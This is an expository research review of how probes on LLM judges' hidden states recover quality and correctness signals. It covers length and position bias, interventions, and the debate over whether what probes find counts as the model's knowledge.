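Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of their six datasets contain human ratings of news summaries or short stories. The researchers converted these ratings into pairwise comparisons. The other three datasets test common sense, for example by asking which of two endings fits a story. Their prompting baseline averaged the verdict probabilities over both orders of each pair, so prompting and probing each ran the model twice per comparison.

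Unsupervised probes beat this baseline in every test case except the smallest Qwen2.5 model. A probe on a small model usually also beat prompting a much larger model from the same family. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly reports that small models that write poorly still have hidden states that contain a lot of information about quality. It proposes that evaluating a text requires less capacity than writing one.

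Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 labeled comparisons, did even better. For the Gemma 2 models, they also beat fine-tuning on the same number of examples, both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to outperform probes when labels are plentiful.

The advantage over fine-tuning was largest for text quality. The paper attributes this to common sense being fairly objective and therefore easier for a model to learn in training, whereas ratings of coherence or empathy depend on the raters. If so, a supervised probe may succeed partly by learning those raters' tastes from the labels, and its score would then overstate how much the model had already learned about quality.

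One way to check this is to test a probe on a different task, since a probe that has learned one group's tastes should do worse elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores on each dataset for Llama 3.1 70B probes that the researchers fitted to one of the other five. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Guessing scores about 0.5.

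| Tested on | Supervised probes from other datasets | Unsupervised probes from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (summaries) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO (sensible answers about time) | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

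The unsupervised probes scored almost the same on a given dataset regardless of which dataset they were trained on, and most of their directions were similar, whereas the supervised directions were nearly unrelated to one another. This is good evidence that the model has a general direction for whether a stated verdict fits, which the same probe can read for both story endings and news summaries. The direction may still include habits that the tasks share, such as a preference for longer answers.

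Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on the easy parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts, where the worse answer usually looks better. Both probes and prompting did worse there, but with Llama 3.1 70B the probes lost less accuracy than prompting did on all but one of the adversarial subsets.

### Removing the probe's direction

If a judge relies on the direction that a probe has found, removing it should damage the judge's verdicts. Maiya and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. After every layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state $x$ with

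$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot p}{p\cdot p}\,p$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction. This leaves $x$ unchanged except that it no longer has any component along $p$.

The judges did about as well as before, with F1 scores changing by between −0.01 and +0.03 for both kinds of probe. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges don't use these directions when they evaluate answers.

They offer two explanations. The first is that a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so many directions may separate good answers from bad ones. A probe finds only one, and the model could lose that direction and still use others. The second is that the probe reads hidden states from a "1" or "2" that is already in the text, whereas a judge has to choose its verdict before that token exists. The probe may therefore detect whether the model accepts a statement it has just read, which need not involve the same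 features as producing a verdict.

Another weakness of the test is that the researchers fitted the direction at the last layer but removed it from every layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. The null result is therefore stronger evidence that the judge does not depend on this direction than that it does not use the information.

### When the worse answer looks better

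Mukherjee and Sitaram studied a larger set of judges, with a main panel of 50 open models from 21 families, and focused on cases where verdicts go wrong. On adversarial LLMBar, the panel's verdicts agreed with the human labels only 48.3% of the time when the answers were shown in a single order, and 45.6% when verdicts were averaged over both orders. Averaging removed a position bias that had pulled accuracy toward 50%, which left the judges' preference for longer answers more visible. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part.

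They saved the hidden states just before the judge gives its verdict, in both answer orders, and trained two probes on them without using contrast pairs. The simpler probe uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. This gives a provisional verdict for each layer, and the probe learns how to weight the layers. Its accuracy was 75.8%. The second probe reads a compressed version of the hidden states and reached 84.6%.

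Choosing the shorter answer is right on about 80% of these pairs, so the probes might have learned only that rule. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed everything that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, lists, bold text and digits, before they trained the probes. The second probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. With shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn, it scored 50.7%.

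Controlling for surface features therefore removed about half of the probe's margin above chance, nearly all of it because of length. The other half remained, and it was present in all 50 judges. On a subset where length did not favor either answer, the simpler probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2%. The controls cover only the measured features, but they make it hard to attribute the whole result to length.

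### How length predicts the gain

The improvement varies greatly between benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for the 50 judges, next to that of the length-only classifier.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
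| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length classifier the *surface-confound score*. Across eight benchmarks, its rank correlation with the simpler probe's gain over a single-order verdict is 0.90, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. The judges' average accuracy predicts the gain much less well (0.21). A second run gave similar results, but it used the same benchmarks, so the relationship may not hold on others. As a rule of thumb, the researchers recommend a probe when the score is above about 0.75 and order averaging otherwise.

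This correlation has two possible explanations. When length strongly predicts a benchmark's labels, a judge that favors the wrong length makes many errors, which a probe could correct by using better information about the answers. But those benchmarks are also where a probe gains most from learning the length rule itself. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats the probe. The surface controls show that both effects occur on LLMBar.

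The JudgeBench result is the most relevant to whether judges have hidden knowledge of correctness, because its labels mark correct answers and answer length barely predicts which one is correct. The probe scored 54.8% on it, about the same as the order-averaged verdict. Either the judges' hidden states contain little information about which answer is correct, or the probe could not extract it using the available labels. Either way, the large gains on LLMBar do not carry over to identifying correct solutions to hard problems.

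The probes also do not transfer directly from one benchmark to another. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 percentage points when applied to RewardBench 2, and probes trained on seven benchmarks beat the judges' verdicts on the eighth in only one of eight attempts. Each probe probably learns, in part, how length relates to quality in its own benchmark. The unsupervised probes of Maiya and colleagues have no labels to learn this from, which may be why they transferred much better.

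### Changing hidden states while a judge runs

A probe shows only that some information is present. To find out what affects the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the hidden states of 41 judges. In one experiment, they ran a judge on a pair with the answers swapped, copied its hidden state at one layer into the run with the original order, and let the model finish. This first changed the verdict reliably at 58% of the way through the model, while the logit lens could not decode the final verdict until 91%. The middle layers therefore contain information that can determine the verdict before it is in a form that the output weights can decode. The locations are approximate because the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

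Other interventions targeted the judges' biases. Position bias depends partly on a few *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the heads involved are fairly consistent across benchmarks.

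For length bias, the researchers found the direction in the hidden states that represents length and removed it. Their measure of the bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with the human labels did not improve. It should have improved if length bias had merely outweighed a sound preference in the judge. The result suggests that the judges do not fully use the quality information that the probe finds, even after the length direction is removed.

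### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse. *Decodability* means that a probe can predict the human preference from a judge's hidden states. *Causal influence* means that changing those hidden states changes the verdict. *Causal use* means that the judge used the particular information the probe reads to reach its verdict.

In the earlier example of the two answers about the Berlin Wall, a probe might correctly identify the answer with the right date, and changing a middle layer might flip the verdict. Both could happen even if the date had no effect on the verdict and the change worked by altering what the model represents about length. To show that the judge uses the date, a researcher would have to change only the information about the date and find that the verdict changes accordingly.

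The probes show that a judge's preferences can be decoded from its hidden states, and the interventions show that changing those states can change its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram say explicitly that they have not shown that the judge uses the decoded information to reach its verdict. They also found almost no relationship (0.06) between how early an intervention could change a judge's verdict and how much the judge gained from a probe, so evidence of influence can't substitute for evidence of use. The ablation by Maiya and colleagues tests use more directly, and its result was negative for the directions they tried.

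When a probe is right and the judge's verdict is wrong, the result shows that human preferences can be predicted from the judge's hidden states, but not that the judge formed the right preference and then failed to report it. It also leaves open whether the information used by the probe should count as the model's knowledge.

### Using probe verdicts as training labels

A probe can be useful even if the judge ignores the information the probe reads. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by labeling a set of answer pairs three ways: with a judge's verdicts, the simpler probe's predictions and the original human labels. They then trained small models to prefer the chosen answers and tested the models on held-out pairs with human labels.

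On adversarial LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% when trained on a Qwen2.5 judge's verdicts and 78.7% when trained on probe labels, close to the 82.5% it reached with human labels. Switching from verdicts to probe labels raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 62.5% to 77.5%. On RewardBench 2, the gains were only 1 to 3 points.

The LLMBar test had just 80 held-out pairs, all from the same benchmark as the training pairs. The probe in this experiment could still use length, so some of its benefit may have come from teaching the small models to prefer short answers. A fourth set of labels based on length alone would have tested this.

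With 256 human labels, the simpler probe averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%, and a majority vote over five sampled verdicts gave 58.1%. The probe's advantage came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge on 3,349 labels, with standard, unadjusted settings, produced 65.9% accuracy, below both the probe (75.3%) and the original judge (70.0%). Most of the drop in accuracy came from safety comparisons. In a separate test with four judges and 256 labels, LoRA fine-tuning beat the probe, 72.4% to 63.4%. Probes take little compute and are sometimes competitive with fine-tuning, but Maiya and colleagues' finding that probes beat fine-tuning does not hold in general.

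### Scores for single answers

Many judges grade one answer at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. This format has no first or second answer to favor, but the written scores can vary when a judge rates the same answer again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the same answers ten times each. Even for the most consistent judges, fewer than 80% of the ratings matched the most common one.

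The scores also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave the better answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. Two answers with the same written score can still differ in the probabilities the model assigned to each possible score.

Girrbach and colleagues compared three ways to recover finer distinctions. The first averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did. The second uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The third trains a probe on the hidden state at the point where the model would write its score. The table gives each method's average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs, with every answer rated separately. It also gives each method's average correlation with reference scores from people or GPT-4 on other datasets.

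| Judge | Measure | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Accuracy on pairs | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | Correlation with scores | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on pairs | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correlation with scores | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | Accuracy on pairs | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |
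| Prometheus-v2 7B | Correlation with scores | 0.36 | none | 0.03 | 0.40 |

Prometheus, a model built for judging, is the clearest example of an output format hiding information. It did not follow the new prompts, so its token probabilities were useless, but a probe on its hidden states did better than its written scores. For Phi-4, whose token probabilities were already informative, the probe added nothing to the weighted average.

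The probes for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B ranked pairs of answers more accurately than written scores did, but their outputs correlated less well with the reference scores. Accuracy on pairs depends only on which answer scores higher, while correlation also depends on the distances between scores. Girrbach and colleagues think their training method pushed the probes' outputs toward the extremes.

On JudgeBench, the probes Girrbach and colleagues trained for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B reached 88–90% accuracy, and their Prometheus probe reached 79–80%, although that model's written scores gave only 54%. These results are hard to reconcile with the work on pairs, in which Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost nothing to recover on JudgeBench. The training data differed, since Girrbach and colleagues used large sets of preferred and rejected answers from elsewhere, but it would be surprising if this alone made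 a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model so accurate on hard problems. A cue other than length may separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, so these results are weak evidence of hidden knowledge until someone explains why the two studies differ.

### Combining scores from several layers

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, improved single-answer scores without training a probe on hidden states. They applied the output weights to every layer and took only the logits for the permitted scores. If $z_{l,s}$ is layer $l$'s logit for score $s$, the combined logit is

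$$z_s=\sum_{l=0}^{L} w_l\,z_{l,s}$$

A softmax turns the combined logits into a probability for each possible grade, and the final grade is the average of the possible grades, weighted by those probabilities. The layer weights $w_l$ can all be equal, or researchers can learn them once from a small set of human scores.

Lai and colleagues compared the grades with human scores on three benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation was 0.386 for the written score, 0.429 for the weighted average from the last layer, 0.482 with equal layer weights and 0.484 with learned layer weights. Learning the weights hardly helped here, so most of the improvement must have come from information already in the score logits of earlier layers. It helped more for InternLM3-8B, raising the correlation from 0.436 with equal weights to 0.501.

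The same study tested a score based on the answer's string probability. That score's average correlation with human scores was slightly negative for five of the six models and 0.217 for the other. For these ordinary written answers, asking the model for a grade was far more informative than measuring how probable the answer was.

In the two models that Lai and colleagues examined by layer, scores from roughly layers 20 to 30 agreed best with people, and scores from the last layer agreed less well. They suggest that the last layer specializes in predicting the next token and loses finer distinctions. Maiya and colleagues found that probes work as well at the last layer as at any other. Both findings can be true because a trained probe can use any direction in the hidden state, while the logits for the scores depend on only a few. The last layer can retain the information in directions that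 have little effect on the score.

Better grades also helped to select training data. Lai and colleagues trained a model on the highest-graded tenth of 52,000 examples, and it won 12.65% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model, after an adjustment for length. Selecting examples by written score gave 9.42%. Choosing the longest responses gave 11.82%, so selecting for length, a surface feature, was enough to get most of the improvement.

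### One evaluation and several output formats

A judge can give conflicting answers when only the requested format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-12B gave two matching sentences a similarity score of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers propose that a model first evaluates the text independently of the format, and that separate components then turn the result into a score or a label.

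They tested five models on grammar, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), sentence similarity, restaurant reviews and the quality of answers. For each task, they estimated which connections between model components mattered most when the model gave a score, and which mattered most when it gave a label such as yes or no. They call the part common to both formats the *latent evaluator*, and it lies mainly in the middle and later layers. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in a run on a corrupted prompt recovered nearly all of the original difference in scores.

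Switching off the latent evaluator destroyed the models' ability to score text. It also damaged their factual knowledge, though in four of the five models the damage was usually smaller than from switching off the same number of random components. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to 20% without the random components. Gemma-3-12B's fell from 79% to 18% without the evaluator, but only to 56% without the random components. Evaluation is thus partly separate from factual recall in some models and closely tied to it in others.

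Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the same evaluation underlies both scores and labels. They copied the latent evaluator's activity from a prompt that had produced a score of 5 into a prompt that normally produces a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the label positive in at least 99% of cases for entailment, similarity and answer quality. The model produced "Yes" or "Entailment" and never "5", so the later components had converted the evaluation into the label format.

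The transfer usually failed in the other models. It changed more than half of the labels in only 7 of 24 model-task combinations, and five of those involved Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute the failures to the components that produce the label, especially when the model must choose among three labels, as in entailment. They acknowledge that the copied activity might instead be specific to the scoring format. Their account therefore has strong support in one model and is a plausible hypothesis for the rest.

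They also looked for a single direction that changes the score when they alter it, whereas an ordinary probe's direction only has to predict a label. Although they did not fit this direction to human labels, the correlation between readings along it and the reference labels usually came within a few points of a supervised probe's. This is closer to evidence of causal use than the other studies provide, because the same direction affects the output and tracks quality. But this evidence concerns the judge's score, so it does not show that the judge uses the extra information that a probe recovers when the verdict is wrong.

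### Why results differ by task format

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose that reading hidden states helps when the error enters at the output stage. In paired comparisons, a judge's habit of favoring a certain position or length can lead it to pick the worse answer. In single-answer scoring, a coarse scale or poorly spread probabilities can hide real differences. Bypassing the output can help in both cases, but it adds little when the output already works well. Feldhus and colleagues found that a simple probability-weighted average did better than their internal direction on restaurant reviews, where the scale of 1 to 5 matches the stars that people gave.

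Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted from this account that probes would bring no gain when judges grade single answers against a rubric, since there is no second answer to create a position or length cue. They tested this on two sets of human scores for text in Indian languages, using 50 judges on the first and 44 on the second, and the prediction held. On the first set, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' scores and 0.017 for a probe's. On the second, it was 0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for a probe's.

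The result is compatible with the researchers' account but does little to confirm it. The judges' scores were almost unrelated to the human ones to begin with, so the output stage had hardly any information to lose. The researchers also had only 80 human scores per benchmark, which may be too few to train a useful probe. And scoring answers one at a time does not remove length bias, because a judge can still give longer answers higher scores.

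Human scores may also depend on qualities that judges weigh differently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% as high. Most of that gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. When judges and people apply different standards, a probe that reads a judge's evaluation more accurately will match the judge's standard more closely. To match the human standard, the probe needs human labels, so it learns from those labels as well as from the judge.

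## Whether what a probe finds counts as the model's knowledge

A probe can predict which answer people prefer even when the model's own verdict is wrong. The information the probe uses might already be in the model, or it might come from the probe's training labels or a flaw in the test. Before calling this information the model's knowledge, researchers need to define what counts as knowledge and rule out the other sources.

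### A definition based on ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a definition for simple facts, such as who wrote a book. They take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (the same answer in different wordings) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. According to that method, the model's knowledge of the fact is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

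$$K(S)=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(a,w)\text{ with }S(q,a)>S(q,w)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

An *external* method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an *internal* one can also use its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal method $T$ has a higher average score than every external method, by a margin $\Delta$ large enough to rule out chance:

$$\bar K(T)>\max_{S\ \text{external}}\bar K(S)+\Delta$$

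In one of their examples, they ask Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the candidate answers are correct and four are wrong, so there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Answer | Correct? | String probability | Verdict probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
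| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When asked about each answer, the model gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Its knowledge is therefore 0.625 by the best external method and 1 by the probe, a relative gap of 60%. The definition depends only on the order of the scores. Used as a yes-or-no classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, this probe would reject all six answers.

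The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three open models each generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe beat all the external methods for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

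The practical gain was smaller. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing from the 1,000 samples by string probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing by probe raised it to 23.7%. When missing reference answers were added to the choices, choosing by probe was right 32.0% of the time. Much of the hidden knowledge therefore helps only if someone else supplies the right answer, which is the usual situation for a judge.

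### A trained probe against untrained outputs

A model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three external scores. None of the three was trained, whereas the probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions. A classifier trained on the model's token probabilities would also count as external, and it might narrow the 40% gap, though a better probe could widen it again.

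*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives an example of how well a trained classifier can do without access to hidden states. Three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's verdict probability had an AUROC of 0.696. A classifier that saw only seven surface features of the solution, such as its length and number of digits, reached 0.771, even though it was trained on a different set of problems.

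This was the only one of six such comparisons in which surface features clearly beat the verdict, and a probe trained on MATH did better still, at 0.865. But the surface-feature result shows that a trained classifier can beat an untrained verdict probability without finding anything hidden. Gulati and Wunder say a fairer test would train the same classifier on output signals, including the verdict probability, surface features and the solution's likelihood, but neither study ran that test.

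In the work on facts, the labels probably taught the probe how to read information the model already had, not the answers themselves. Labels about some married couples cannot teach a linear classifier who married whom in other couples. Gekhman and colleagues also removed overlapping questions from the training data, and found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000.

The probe's training data could have taught it to favor answers the model was likely to produce, because the correct answer in each pair was the model's own default answer and the wrong one came from more random sampling. But a probe that had learned this would rank an answer the model never produced near the bottom, and this probe often ranked such an answer first.

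Learning from labels is harder to rule out when a probe predicts preferences, because raters' tastes carry over from one pair to the next.

### Controls that changed a probe's accuracy

Mistakes in testing can also make a probe look much better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects large errors in its first version, from April 2026. The study looks for human preferences in the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The data come from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies.

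| Classifier | First version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network comparing two replies | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe labeling one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The neural network had a position bias, as many model judges do. Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first. In a rerun, it chose the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. Scoring each pair in both orders and combining the scores gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

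The same bias, a preference for the first reply, grew and then disappeared during training, which created a false peak in accuracy. In the first version, accuracy peaked at 95.2% after the second round and fell to 62.4% by the fifth, which Kirin attributed to the learning rate. With both orders scored, accuracy rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%.

The linear probes failed for a different reason. Each pair of replies gave the first probe two examples, the difference between their hidden states and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the examples at random, so one could be in the training set and its reversed copy in the test set. A linear probe that has memorized the first automatically gets the second right. Keeping both examples from a pair on the same side of the split removes this advantage.

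For the probe that labeled single replies, the same mistake pushed accuracy far below chance. About 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to recognize the conversation and give the test reply its partner's label. Kirin had taken the low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies.

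No linear probe could have shown that. Applying its weights to a difference between hidden states is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting:

$$w\cdot(h_X-h_Y)=w\cdot h_X-w\cdot h_Y$$

Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks. The one given both replies together scored 65.6%, and the one given each reply separately scored 64.9%. This difference is too small to settle the question.

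A third mistake had lowered accuracy in an intermediate version. The program shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only part where the two replies differ. This helped make the inputs identical in 649 of 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted those pairs as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation raised the comparable probe's accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%.

The corrected results still beat always choosing the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time, so the hidden states contain some information about preference beyond length. But the study covers one model family and one dataset, and the probe could have learned the raters' tastes from its 32,000 training pairs.

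### Probes trained without labels

If labels can teach a probe what to find, one solution is to train it without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimize

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

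The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. A probe with these properties was meant to find what the model treats as true, even on questions that people cannot answer.

Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. Suppose one version of a comparison says that the longer answer is better and the other says that the shorter one is. A probe that detects only length could give the first version 0.99 and the second 0.01. Under the formula, its loss would be 0.0001, the same as for a probe that detected the truth with equal confidence. The same objection applies to the unsupervised probes of Maiya and colleagues, which could also find length if it varied more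 than quality.

Some later results fit the objection. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". They scored probes on a scale where 0 matches the performance of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 1 matches that of a probe trained on correct answers in ordinary prompts. Contrast-consistent search scored 0.54 when trained only on easy questions in ordinary prompts, but 0.15 when trained on all kinds of examples, including those with Bob. A supervised probe on the same kind of statement pairs scored 0.75.

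Varying the phrasing hurt the unsupervised methods even more. With Mistral 7B, mixing prompt templates reduced the score of contrast-consistent search from 0.67 to −0.01, while the supervised probe's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised the unsupervised score to 0.52. We would expect this pattern if differences in phrasing had become more prominent than differences in truth, although Mallen and colleagues tested this on only one model.

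Unsupervised probes that worked well on ordinary prompts usually worked well on the prompts with Bob too, and they rarely switched to tracking the model's wrong output. Supervised probes were less predictable and depended more on the choice of layer. Even so, moderate success by an unsupervised probe is weak evidence that it has found knowledge, because some probes with random weights also separated true from false reasonably well once labels were used to choose which direction meant "true".

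### Recall and truth

A probe that predicts correct answers may be detecting whether the model has information about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama, whom training text often links to Chicago. A model may use that link to say correctly that he studied there, and also to say wrongly that he was born there. For an obscure person, it may have no such link and produce a plausible city.

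The researchers sorted wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as association-driven. For Llama-3-8B, this gave 1,406 association-driven errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers.

In a study by Cheang and colleagues, a probe on the last token's hidden state separated correct answers from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The answer's token probability scored 0.49 on association-driven errors and 0.86 on the others. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, regardless of whether the result is true.

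Part of the contrast follows from how they sorted the errors. They put an error in the second group if it depended little on the subject, so it is unsurprising that hidden states distinguish these errors from correct answers that depend on the subject more. The score of 0.69 for association-driven errors is more informative. It suggests that the hidden states contain some information about truth, but much less than a test on mixed errors would imply.

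These errors are also more common on familiar topics, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A probe may therefore be least reliable on the topics users ask about most.

Gekhman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, because recognizing the subject does not by itself favor one answer over another. The same applies when a judge compares two answers to one question, but a wrong answer with a strong association, such as Chicago, can still mislead the judge. A probe can sometimes overcome such an association. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "BMW" below both correct answers although the model was very likely to write it.

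Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that probes for wrong answers rely on two sources of information. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the key words in the question, the probe's output changed sharply for some examples and barely changed for others. In the second group, it stayed almost the same even when they removed the question. The pattern appeared across 12 models and four sets of questions.

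Luo and colleagues call these the *question-anchored* and *answer-anchored* pathways. The models were more often right on question-anchored examples, which also tended to involve better-known subjects. They infer that the probe uses the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and relies on patterns in the answer when the model lacks that knowledge.

It is often impossible to tell whether an answer is correct without seeing the question. "Columbia" is right for the capital of South Carolina but wrong for the capital of North Carolina. A longer answer may contain enough detail to check on its own. When it doesn't, a probe that works without the question must be using something like the answer's wording or how confident it sounds, which is closer to a linguistic prior than to knowledge of the fact.

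The two groups exist partly by definition, because the researchers sorted examples by whether the probe's prediction changed. But a separate measure of how much the question contributed also had two peaks, and treating the groups differently improved detection. On one set of questions, an ordinary probe for Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.70. Combining specialized probes for the two groups raised it to 0.75, and adjusting how strongly the answer drew on the question raised it to 0.79.

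Researchers could run the same check on a probe for a judge by removing the user's question and leaving only the two answers. If the probe's output stayed the same in cases where the question is needed to tell which answer is correct, the probe would probably not be detecting knowledge of correctness.

### Correctness or the model's own belief

Even a probe that uses the question may track what the model believes rather than what is true. Suppose the model's beliefs are right in 95 of 100 labeled cases. A probe that copies those beliefs will be 95% accurate, and so will a probe that tracks the truth but makes random mistakes in 5% of cases. We can tell the two apart by checking the five cases where the model's belief is wrong.

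Those five cases are also the only ones in which the model could have knowledge of correctness that its belief does not reflect. A high score on the other 95 is not evidence of such knowledge, because the judge's belief is already correct in those cases.

Gulati and Wunder acknowledge this ambiguity in their results. Their probe often found errors that the verdict probability missed, but this might be because it measured the judge's belief more precisely than a single output token does. They did not test cases in which belief and correctness differed, so they claim only that the probe predicts errors.

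A related problem is that a dataset's labels record what people know, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no information either way. They tested probes on 16 models, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes whose only categories are true and false often classified such statements with high confidence, though the models could not have learned anything about them.

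Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, which has a third category for statements that are neither true nor false for the model, classified statements more accurately and transferred better to new subjects. They also tested whether each probe's direction affected the model's output, by shifting the hidden state along it just before the final words of a statement and comparing the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. Their probe had the largest specific effect, at 0.439 on their scale, but an existing probe that transferred poorly came close, at 0.411. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes even if it doesn't reliably indicate what the model knows.

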